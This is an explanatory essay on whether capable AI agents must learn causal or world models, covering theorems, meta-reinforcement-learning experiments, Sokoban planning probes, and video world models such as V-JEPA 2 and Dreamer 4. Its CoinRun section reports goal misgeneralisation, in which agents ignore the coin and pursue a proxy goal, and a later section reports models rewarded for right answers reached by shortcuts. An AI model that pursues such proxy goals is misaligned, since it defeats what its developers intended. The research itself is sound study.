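For tasks with many steps, the workshop paper treats two neighbouring steps as one decision problem, with the earlier action following a fixed policy. This is enough to find the causes that operate throughout the task if those causes stay the same over time. If they change, the observer may miss some. For example, irrigation has almost no effect on soil that rain has already saturated, so data from two days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation doesn't affect soil moisture. The observer would have to repeat the procedure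 in the dry season or treat the time of year as another variable.

The method can also recover the causes relevant to several agents from one agent's policies by treating the other agents' decisions as part of the environment. Ceriscioli's subjects for further work include imperfect agents and algorithms that scale to larger problems. The workshop algorithm scales poorly because its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

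### Having the information and having a model

Richens and Everitt claim that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Anyone who knew how the agent would act under every shift could answer any question the causal model answers. This doesn't imply that the agent represents the model internally or uses it to make decisions.

In the guessing task, an agent could store the two flipping points from the table above, 0.167 for do(X=0) and 0.375 for do(X=1). It would guess perfectly in both cases, and an observer could work out that X affects Y. But the agent would contain only two numbers and a rule for comparing them with p. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls the theorem behavioural for this reason, and describes the phrase "world model" as misleading. It compares the theorem to a well-known result in decision theory, which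 lets an observer construct a utility function from an agent's consistent choices between gambles. An agent can make such choices without containing a utility function.

The recovered graph also depends on which variables the observer asks about. In the post's example, an observer asks a person or a language model about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, and then about diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. The method would produce a different graph for each set of variables. Each graph would describe what the agent's decisions imply about those variables, but might not match the concepts the agent uses.

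A table of flipping points becomes impractical in larger environments. With 20 variables that can each be 0 or 1, there are 524,288 ways to fix the other 19 while measuring one. An agent of reasonable size couldn't store a separate number for each, so it would have to exploit regularities in the environment. A causal graph with few arrows is one efficient way to do this, as Pearl argued in the causaLens interview. That makes an internal causal model more likely, but the theorem doesn't rule out other compact methods, which might also work. Researchers would have to examine an agent's internals to tell which method it uses, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte did when they edited their transformer's activity and watched its answers change.

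### Does the premise contain the conclusion?

The theorem can seem circular. Its premise is that the agent responds correctly to every intervention, and a complete set of correct responses to interventions seems to be the same thing as a causal model.

Richens and Everitt point out that the agent provides much less than this. It reports only its best decision for a single utility and never has to predict any other variable. Yet these decisions determine all the causal relationships among the variables that influence the utility, including hidden variables. In the example above, guesses about Y revealed how Z affects X.

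Richens and Everitt avoid another kind of circularity. Earlier research on *transportability* established what causal knowledge a learner needs in a new environment if all of its assumptions are about causal structure. Richens and Everitt say it would beg the question to conclude from this that every adaptable agent needs causal knowledge, because neural networks rely on many other assumptions, which might have been enough. Their own theorems allow the agent to use any assumptions.

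I think this answers the charge of circularity, since someone could accept the premise without seeing that the conclusion follows. But the premise is still very demanding. To have no regret, the agent in the guessing task must choose correctly at both p = 0.374 and p = 0.376, which it can do only if its behaviour reflects the value of q almost exactly. Someone who doubts that a particular system has causal knowledge will therefore also doubt that it is this robust, and the theorem can't settle that disagreement. Pearl could accept every step of the proof and conclude that systems without causal models will fail under some shifts.

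## Must an agent that reaches many goals have a model of its environment?

The theorem for changed environments concerns an agent with one task in many versions of the world. For many AI agents, though, the environment stays the same but people keep giving them new goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt proved that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned a *world model*, which predicts the next state of the environment from its present state and an action.

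The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it directly. *Model-free* reinforcement learning similarly adjusts a policy to earn more reward without building an explicit model. Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that if such training ever produces an agent that can handle long tasks in general, the agent will have learned a model anyway.

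### Goals made of many steps

In the theorem, the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can reach any state from any other.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called sub-goals, and its *depth*, n, is the number of them. Goals can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

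The agent's *failure rate*, δ, compares it with the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal with probability 0.5 and δ is 0.04, this agent must reach it with probability at least 0.48. Suppose this holds for every goal up to depth n. Then anyone who knows how the agent responds to each goal can estimate every transition probability, with

|error| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.04, the error is at most about 0.10 for n = 50 and 0.03 for n = 500. Longer goals can make up for unreliability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent at goals of depth 500 also has an error of at most 0.10. Agents can still be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.01, with n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability.

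### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to infer that probability from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then push the closed door ten times, with at most k pushes opening it, or it can press a blue button and do the same, with more than k pushes opening it. The buttons don't affect the door, so they only show which alternative the robot has chosen.

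The best robot chooses whichever alternative is more likely. The chance of at most six successes is 35 percent and of at most seven is 62 percent, so the robot presses blue for every k up to 6 and red from k = 7. The observer subtracts 0.5 from this switching point of 7 and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. As in the guessing task, the robot never states a probability, and here the observer needs to see only its first move.

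A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot can choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the other, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate can be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. Each push involves two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the button adds another, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. This is why the formula contains n−1.

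These goals are rather artificial, since "at most seven successes" covers hundreds of possible sequences. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, the robot might choose between trying for three successful pushes in a row and trying for one failed push. The best robot chooses the three successes, which have a 34 percent chance, against 30 percent for the failure. If it needs four successes in a row, the chance falls to 24 percent, so it chooses the failure. These two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, compared with 1/√n in the formula above.

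### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not these probabilities themselves. If a robot with one attempt prefers pushing the door to pulling it, pushing must work at least as often as pulling, but both might nearly always work or nearly always fail. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices can't be used to bound any individual transition probability.

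The guessing task also involved a single decision, but the observer could learn a probability from it by announcing a shift with a known probability and seeing when the agent's guess flipped. The door example has no known probability to compare with, so the observer has to use repeated attempts.

A single long-term goal isn't enough either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one reward function contains a fixed amount of information about the environment, equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, enough to list one action for each state. A transition model of the same environment needs 100 probability distributions, one for each action in each state, so 46 bits can't specify it with any precision.

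### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment of this size, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from records of random actions that were 500 to 10,000 steps long. A simplified version of the method then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Goals deeper than about 100 hardly improved the estimates, probably because the remaining errors came from the agents themselves.

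All the agents violated the theorem's main assumption. Each failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the formula gave no guarantee. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that assumes only a low average failure rate and lets agents choose at random. The limit on the average error has one part that shrinks as goals get longer and another that is proportional to the average failure rate. Longer goals don't remove the second part, because an agent might know nothing about a few transitions and fail only the goals that depend on them.

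The experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's transition model from its choices without looking inside the agent. It doesn't show that model-free training produces a world model, because each agent built a transition model from its training data and planned with it.

### Why new environments demand more than new goals

A transition model contains interventional knowledge, since it predicts what will happen if the agent takes an action. (This assumes that the agent's choices aren't confounded, which Nayebi states as a separate condition.) But it may not show how the variables within a state affect one another. In the earlier example, a button starts a motor and lights a lamp. If pressing it turns both on 80 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing, the motor might power the lamp, or the lamp might trigger a light sensor that starts the motor.

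| Action | If the motor powers the lamp | If the lamp starts the motor |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | both come on 80% of the time | both come on 80% of the time |
| Press it after someone removes the bulb | the motor runs 80% of the time | the motor never runs |

While the bulb is in place, the transition model is the same in both cases. So for any goal, however long, the same policy is best in both, and an agent can follow it without knowing how the motor and lamp are connected.

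Now suppose someone removes the bulb, and the agent has one press to get a motor running. It can press the usual button or use a backup motor that starts half the time. The usual button is better if the motor powers the lamp, but the backup is better if the lamp starts the motor. Without practice, the agent can be sure of choosing correctly only if it knows which way the causal link runs.

Richens, Abel and colleagues make this argument for any two variables that change together, and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. They suggest that Pearl's ladder may have a version for agents, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. They haven't worked out exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to reach many goals. Nayebi proved that even a perfect transition model isn't generally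 enough to answer counterfactual questions, unless the outcome of every action is certain.

The size of this gap depends on what the agent can do. If it could remove the bulb itself, its transition model would have to include what the button does without a bulb. Recording the state more often might also narrow the gap, if the motor and the lamp start at slightly different times. An agent that reaches many goals must therefore know the effects of its own actions, but it needn't know what would happen if someone changed a variable it can't control. For Pearl's critique, this means success at many goals is evidence of some interventional knowledge, but not of a full causal model.

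### Agents that can't see the whole state

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and doesn't choose at random. Cifuentes removed both assumptions, though agents that randomise must have a failure rate below one half. An agent that always tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would succeed at least half as often as the best choice, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

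The theorem still holds if the agent can't see anything. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually push the door as often as it needs to. Only its first choice, between red and blue, requires knowledge of the probability. The agent can reach a goal without realising it, because the goals refer to the true state of the environment.

If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, and every state looked the same, the agent could act perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that the result might not hold if the agent had to reach goals quickly. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) examines a related case, in which later rewards count for less.

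An agent that can't see the whole state also needs a memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an action will work 90 percent of the time after one and 10 percent after the other, and the agent has to bet on whether it will work. If its memory doesn't distinguish the histories, it will be right 50 percent of the time on average, although 90 percent was possible. Its failure rate, which is the shortfall as a share of the best possible result, is therefore 44 percent. Nayebi generalised this argument to show that any agent with a low enough average failure rate must remember the differences that matter for its decisions.

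### When nobody says which environment it is

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent is told how its environment has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that must find this out themselves. Yamin, Deka and colleagues proved that if two environments require different actions in the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that place with a different memory in each environment.

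They illustrated this with a simulated corridor that leads to a fork. The agent is told whether its goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm, but not whether the up and down controls are swapped, as they are in half the episodes. An agent without memory that always commits to an arm would succeed half the time. The memoryless agent they trained succeeded only 19 percent of the time, because it often hesitated at the fork or turned back. An agent that could see its last three steps succeeded 88 percent of the time. Two agents with *recurrent* networks, which carry information forward between steps, succeeded 75 and 78 percent of the time.

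The agents with memory had to experiment to find out whether the controls were swapped. When they first reached the fork, a simple classifier could not determine this from their internal activity. After they had moved into an arm and come back, the classifier was correct at least 97 percent of the time. For the agent without memory, it never did better than chance. This supports the idea that agents can learn about their environment by acting and then use what they learned.

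However, the simulation doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem compares each agent with one that already knows which environment it is in. In the corridor, an agent without that knowledge has to try a control to learn how the controls work, so it can't avoid some wrong first moves. These mistakes put it further behind the informed agent than the theorem allows.

To succeed here, an agent also needs to remember only one bit, which records whether the controls are swapped. Yamin and colleagues proved that someone could reconstruct the local effects of actions from an agent's memory, but only if the memory also holds enough information to predict success at a range of extra one-step goals. They tried this by training a second network to predict the next position at the fork from an agent's memory and action. For one recurrent agent, these predictions were wrong 17 percent of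 the time, compared with 46 percent for always guessing the most common position. For the agent without memory, the predictions were no better than that guess.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model is much older than these results. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, devices like thermostats that keep some quantity steady. They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, roughly meaning that the two have the same structure. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still disagree about what it shows.

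Conant and Ashby's paper shows less than its title claims. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain that its theorem is about regulators having a deterministic policy, which always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model of the system, even though it could give the same response to every state. A wedge that holds a door open in any wind would then be a model of the wind. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that because this definition is so permissive, the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models.

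Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original proof doesn't apply to regulators that are more complex than they need to be. They proved a different version, in which an observer can interpret every successful regulator in their setting as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer, so another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same regulator.

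The 2025 theorem avoids the wedge problem. An agent that always pressed the red button would fail badly when k was small, so no constant policy can meet the theorem's conditions. The model the observer recovers also makes specific predictions, which anyone can check against the environment.

### How the agent got its model, and whether it uses it

Richens, Abel and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses this model to plan. In a small environment, the robot could look up stored switching points instead of planning, like the flipping points in the previous section. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks, but that evidence is separate from the theorem.

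The theorem also doesn't show that the agent learned its model by acting. The agents in the experiment learned from random actions, and a passive learner with the same records could have learned the same transition probabilities. Success at many goals is therefore evidence that an agent knows what its actions do, but not of how it learned this.

Like the theorem for changed environments, this conclusion applies only to agents that succeed without practising first. But agents may sometimes need practice. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that hidden confounders, limited data and complexity can prevent anyone from learning an accurate model of a real environment. In such an environment, no agent can be sure of doing well on long new tasks unless it keeps learning as it works.

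## Does reinforcement learning produce causal models in practice?

The theorems in the last two sections describe what an agent must know if it copes with enough changes or reaches enough goals, but they don't prove that training produces such agents. In experiments, some agents have learned to carry out interventions and interpret the results, while others have learned a shortcut that failed as soon as the environment changed. The main difference is whether the training reward ever depended on getting the causes right.

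### Learning to experiment

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network as an agent, with a new system of five variables in every episode. Each variable was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a little noise, with weights of −1, 0 or 1. One variable was always hidden and could act as a confounder. The agent had four steps to collect information before a quiz. In the quiz, the program set one of the four visible variables to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then picked a visible variable and received its value as the reward.

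Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four variables is at −5 and the others average 0. An agent that only avoids the variable at −5 earns about 0. To earn more, an agent has to predict which variable will rise when that one falls. The test used 408 causal graphs that differed from all the training graphs, even after relabelling the variables. The agent's weights were fixed during the test, so it had to work out each new system from its four steps.

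The researchers trained separate agents on different kinds of information and compared their rewards on the new graphs.

| What the agent saw after choosing a variable | Result |
|---|---|
| Observational: a natural sample in which that variable happened to equal 5 | Beat the best possible score from correlations alone, but only when the quiz variable had a cause of its own |
| Interventional: a sample after setting that variable to 5 | Beat the observational agent clearly when a hidden confounder affected the quiz variable, but only marginally overall (p = 0.06) |
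| Counterfactual: the same, with a quiz about what would have happened in the last trial | Beat the interventional agent, but only when noise decided which variable was highest |

These advantages appeared where causal theory predicts them. If a variable has no causes, for example, seeing it at −5 and setting it to −5 have the same implications for the other variables, so causal reasoning can't improve on correlations.

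The observational agent's success doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because every quiz in training was an intervention and the reward depended on its result. Over many episodes, the agent could therefore learn which assumptions worked, such as a fixed order of the variables. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's models also had this fixed order.

In all three conditions, agents that chose which variable to examine earned significantly more than agents whose variables were chosen at random. This may be partly because four random choices among four variables miss the one in the quiz 32 percent of the time, while an agent that chooses can try each variable once. The agent received no reward for its first four steps, only penalties for invalid actions, so it learned to experiment only because the results helped in the quiz.

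### What the agent may have learned instead

In a follow-up paper, *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies*, Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2019) reported that the interventional agent came close to the maximum possible score, with or without confounding. They also noticed an easier way to pass the quiz. The effects are linear, so setting a variable to −5 instead of 5 flips the signs of the resulting values, apart from noise. An agent that had tried each of the four variables could recall the relevant trial and pick whichever variable had been lowest, without knowing the causal graph.

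The original paper also tested systems in which effects depended on X + X², but a similar rule could work there. For a direct effect, X + X² is 30 when X is 5 and 20 when X is −5, so the agent could often pick the variable that had been highest. A quiz that set two variables at once would be a better test. The agent would have to leave out any effect of the first variable that normally passes through the second, and no single trial shows how large that effect is.

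The remembered results of trials are still interventional knowledge, and the agent learned to run those trials on systems it had never seen. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce a working method of experiment. The researchers measured only the agent's rewards, so it is unknown whether its network also built a causal graph.

The task also gave the agent a separate action for setting each variable. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, points out that an agent in a physical environment has no "intervene on X" action. It has to learn which sequence of movements changes one thing without changing the rest.

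### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

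A success rate alone may not show whether an agent has learned the intended goal. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The 3.5-point difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

To see why more practice would not have helped, let τ be everything that happens in one attempt at a training level. Let R_coin(τ) be a reward for reaching the coin and R_end(τ) the same reward for reaching the right-hand end. The coin is always at the end, so the two are equal for every attempt that can occur in training. For every policy π, therefore,

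E_π[R_coin(τ)] = E_π[R_end(τ)]

Both rewards rank all policies in the same order and lead to the same changes in the network's weights. The agent can go anywhere in the level, but it cannot move the coin, so its experience gives no evidence for one goal over the other. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier to learn with that network and training algorithm.

Two parts of Langosco and colleagues' agent learned different shortcuts. The agent had an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic learned to associate the wall at the end of the level with reward, and gave its highest estimates near it whether or not a coin was there. The actor learned to move right. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right all 114 times it got there.

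Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Ignoring the coin in those levels must have reduced the total reward only slightly, by less than 1 percent if an agent that ignores the coin still gets it by accident 55 percent of the time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper on the same kind of failure, describes an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. After training, this agent found coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

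A small difference in reward isn't always enough to stop agents from relying on location. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

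These agents could jump over obstacles in levels they had never seen, which requires some causal knowledge of what their moves do, but they were wrong about what caused the reward.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Some researchers have looked inside trained agents' networks to find out whether the agents plan with a model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning and had no built-in planning procedure.

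The researchers trained linear decoders to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. The decoders were much more accurate when given the network's internal activity than when given the board itself. Together, their predictions formed routes that connected boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, these routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still searching for a solution.

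They then edited the plans and found that this changed what the agent did. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they changed the network's activity so that the decoders would read the short route as unused and the long route as the plan. With this change in the last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8 percent of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6 percent. With random changes of a similar size, these figures were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

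*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a similar Sokoban network builds its plans. Some of the network's connections extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Their weights encode how each move changes position, and the researchers describe these weights as part of a learned transition model.

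That description seems right, and it goes beyond the theorem about agents with many goals, which could not show that an agent uses its model to plan. But it is weaker evidence of a causal model. Sokoban has no randomness and the agent sees the whole board, so no hidden variable can confound its experience. Bush and colleagues found that the agent could change its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a game, but the altered boards still followed the usual rules. A harder test would change one of the rules, for example by making boxes slide until they hit something. An agent with a causal model should be able to update that part of its model and keep the rest. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether agents learn to plan in general.

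### Rewarding language models for correct answers

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, often by rewarding a correct final answer. Chang (2026) argues in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that such rewards can't distinguish associational from causal reasoning, because a model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly. Each success then makes the model more likely to use the shortcut again.

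Chang describes a warehouse where packages fall from red shelves 70 percent of the time. The red shelves stand near a busy loading dock, and the activity there causes the falls. If someone put a red shelf far from the dock, packages would fall from it only 10 percent of the time. A system that treats the colour as the cause will still predict falls correctly as long as nobody moves the shelves.

This is the CoinRun problem again. The argument holds when both kinds of reasoning give the same answers throughout training, but it doesn't apply to every reward for correct answers. If some training questions ask what would happen to a red shelf far from the dock, a model that answers 70 percent will lose reward. Chang's own remedy makes the system predict the result of each intervention and penalises wrong predictions. This still rewards correct answers, but it includes questions on which the shortcut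 fails.

Chang tested six language models on 1,360 written scenarios designed to invite causal mistakes. The models received feedback, but their weights didn't change, so the experiments don't test reinforcement learning. Feedback on the reasoning corrected 53 to 59 percent of the errors that persisted after feedback on the answer. But the feedback on reasoning came from critiques written for the benchmark, which contain much more information than a statement that the answer is wrong.

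Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They gave language models a complete description of a causal model with ten variables and asked for a probability after an observation, after an intervention, or in a counterfactual case. They trained some models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mostly on the final answer, and others by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given answers.

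For models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did better on observational and interventional questions. It also did better when the test questions came from a different level of the ladder than the training questions. It reduced a category of reasoning mistakes that included treating an intervention as an observation. Rewarding only the answer can therefore improve causal reasoning, at least when confusing the two kinds of question produces the wrong number.

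The models trained with reinforcement learning had one advantage in this comparison: they could write out their reasoning, while the main supervised models had to answer at once. On observational and interventional questions, the largest model did better when it reasoned without extra training than when it answered directly after supervised training. So some of the reinforcement learning models' better performance came from being able to work through the problem.

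A reward can reinforce a method only if the model sometimes tries it and succeeds, and reinforcement learning also failed in ways that reflect this limit. Before reinforcement learning, models with 3 billion parameters tried to calculate the answers but rarely succeeded. Afterward, they mostly guessed. When trained on counterfactual questions, models of every size did worse on them with reinforcement learning than with supervised training. In the answers the researchers reviewed, no model tried to infer the hidden noise, which is the first step of the standard method.

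Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, got better results on counterfactual questions about short computer programs. One program has an input x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is at most 15, the program returns r − x. Otherwise it returns x + r if r is below 5, and r × x if r is 5 or more. Suppose the program returned −4 when x was 10. Then r must have been 6, so if x had been 20, the program would have returned 120.

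The models were trained on programs with simple if-else branches. The supervised models learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so both groups could reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test programs | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
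| Longer programs with more branches | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| "While" loops, which were not in training | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning also improved performance on counterfactual word problems in mathematics, while supervised training didn't. But supervised training may still be able to produce general skill. The stronger model that supplied the reasoning got 63.1 percent on the programs with "while" loops, and its developers had used supervised training to teach it from a still larger model's written reasoning. The range of the training examples may matter as much as the method.

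In both studies, the prompt contained the causal model, either as a list of probabilities or as a program. The language models learned to reason from that causal model, but they didn't have to find out what causes what. Their only action was to write an answer.

### What training has to include

Varied training helps only if it separates the explanations that the agent might confuse. The agent in the CoinRun follow-up trained on 100,000 different levels, which was enough to teach it to handle new obstacles. But the coin was at the end of every level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. A designer who wants an agent to learn what causes the reward has to think of the likely shortcuts in advance and vary them.

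An agent that can change more of its environment could create some of this variety itself. Suppose each CoinRun level had a lever that moved the coin to a random place. An agent that sometimes pulled the lever would not always get the reward by running to the end, so it could learn to look for the coin. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar benefit from random actions in demonstrations. With enough randomness, their world models' prediction errors were up to 100 times smaller after other agents began to behave adversarially than they were without it.

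But the agent also needs a reason to pull the lever. If the coin starts at the end of the level, the agent reaches the reward fastest by ignoring the lever, and ordinary training will gradually teach it to do so. Dasgupta and colleagues avoided this problem by making the quiz depend on what the agent had found out. Without a later reward of that kind, an agent can get the maximum reward without ever doing the experiment that would reveal its mistake.

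## Can a model learn the effects of actions mostly from video?

Collecting data with robots is slow, and their mistakes can be expensive. Video is plentiful, but it rarely comes with a record of the actions that produced it. Several research groups therefore train a model first to predict video without action data. The model then learns the effects of an agent's actions from a much smaller set of recordings that include those actions.

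Let o be what a camera shows now, o′ what it shows next, and a the action. Then

P(o′ | o) = Σ_a P(o′ | o, a) · P(a | o)

Video alone provides the left side, which mixes together everything that might happen next. A cup on a table may stay there, rise in someone's hand or fall off the edge. The model has to use the labelled recordings to separate this mixture into the results of each action, P(o′ | o, a). It may need few labels because it has already learned how hands and cups move. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) similarly distinguishes passive models, which learn how scenes usually change, from action-conditioned models, which learn how scenes respond to actions.

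### A robot arm with 62 hours of data

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict an internal summary of the missing parts instead of the pixels, so that it could ignore details like the position of every leaf. They note that this network's predictions don't directly take into account the effects of an agent's actions.

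They then froze the network and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. Given the current frame, the arm's position and its next movement, this second network predicts the summary of the next frame. The researchers give the robot a picture of the goal. The robot searches for movements whose predicted result is closest to the picture, makes the first movement, then replans from the new frame.

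The tests took place in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each lab. The table compares the average success rates with those of Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot actions.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
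| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The two systems differ in both their training data and how they choose actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the internet video contributed. But the trials do test intervention, because the robot chose its own movements instead of repeating an operator's. They are good evidence that the model can predict how small arm movements affect nearby objects.

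The tests covered a narrow range of conditions. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, and they provided pictures of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks. All the robots had the same type of arm as in the training data. The tasks also didn't test what the model would predict if, for example, someone had glued the cup to the table.

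The "actions" in the training data are also the arm's measured movements, not the commands that operators sent. The two differ if something blocks the arm. The model learns what happens when the arm moves five centimetres, but a robot can only choose to send the command for that movement.

### Minecraft with few recorded actions

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, measured how many action labels a video model requires. They trained several versions of their system, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, a game of exploring, digging and building, but included the mouse and keyboard actions for only some of it. They then compared each version's predictions with real recordings, using two standard measures of image similarity. They put the results on a scale where a model with no action labels scores 0 percent and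 a model with all of them scores 100 percent.

With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53 percent on one measure and 75 percent on the other. With 100 hours, it reached 85 and 100 percent. In another test, the training data included actions only from the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape. The model scored 76 and 80 percent on the same two measures when predicting the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, two very different-looking regions for which it had only unlabelled video. A version trained without video of the Nether did poorly there.

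The unlabelled video showed the model what the Nether looks like and how its scenes change, and the labelled video showed it what the controls do. The combination works because the controls do much the same thing everywhere in Minecraft. A model could not have learned this from the labelled video alone, and it would make mistakes in a game where the controls were reversed in one region.

The recordings still contain only what players chose to do. In a harder test, a person used a mouse and keyboard to play inside the model and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person could complete 14 of them in Dreamer 4 and 5 in Oasis, an earlier model. After the person placed a few blocks, Oasis often added large structures that nobody had built. It may have done this because players who place a few blocks usually go on to build something. If so, Oasis was predicting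 what players normally do next instead of the result of this player's actions.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against similar mistakes. Suppose a model is given the information that a player is looking for diamonds. If players with that goal often find them in the recordings, the model may predict diamonds whatever the player does. The researchers therefore designed the network so that the current task could not directly influence its predictions of the game. They also trained these predictions on ordinary stretches of play, without favouring successful ones, which would have made the model overestimate the chance of success.

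They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning entirely inside the model. In the real game, the agent found diamonds in 0.7 percent of hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 percent. It was the first agent to find diamonds without practising in the game. For comparison, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained with an earlier version of Dreamer found a diamond within 100 million steps of live play. The evidence about learning from unlabelled video comes from the tests with fewer labels, not from the diamond result, because the training data for that result included the players' actions throughout.

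### Inferring actions from the video itself

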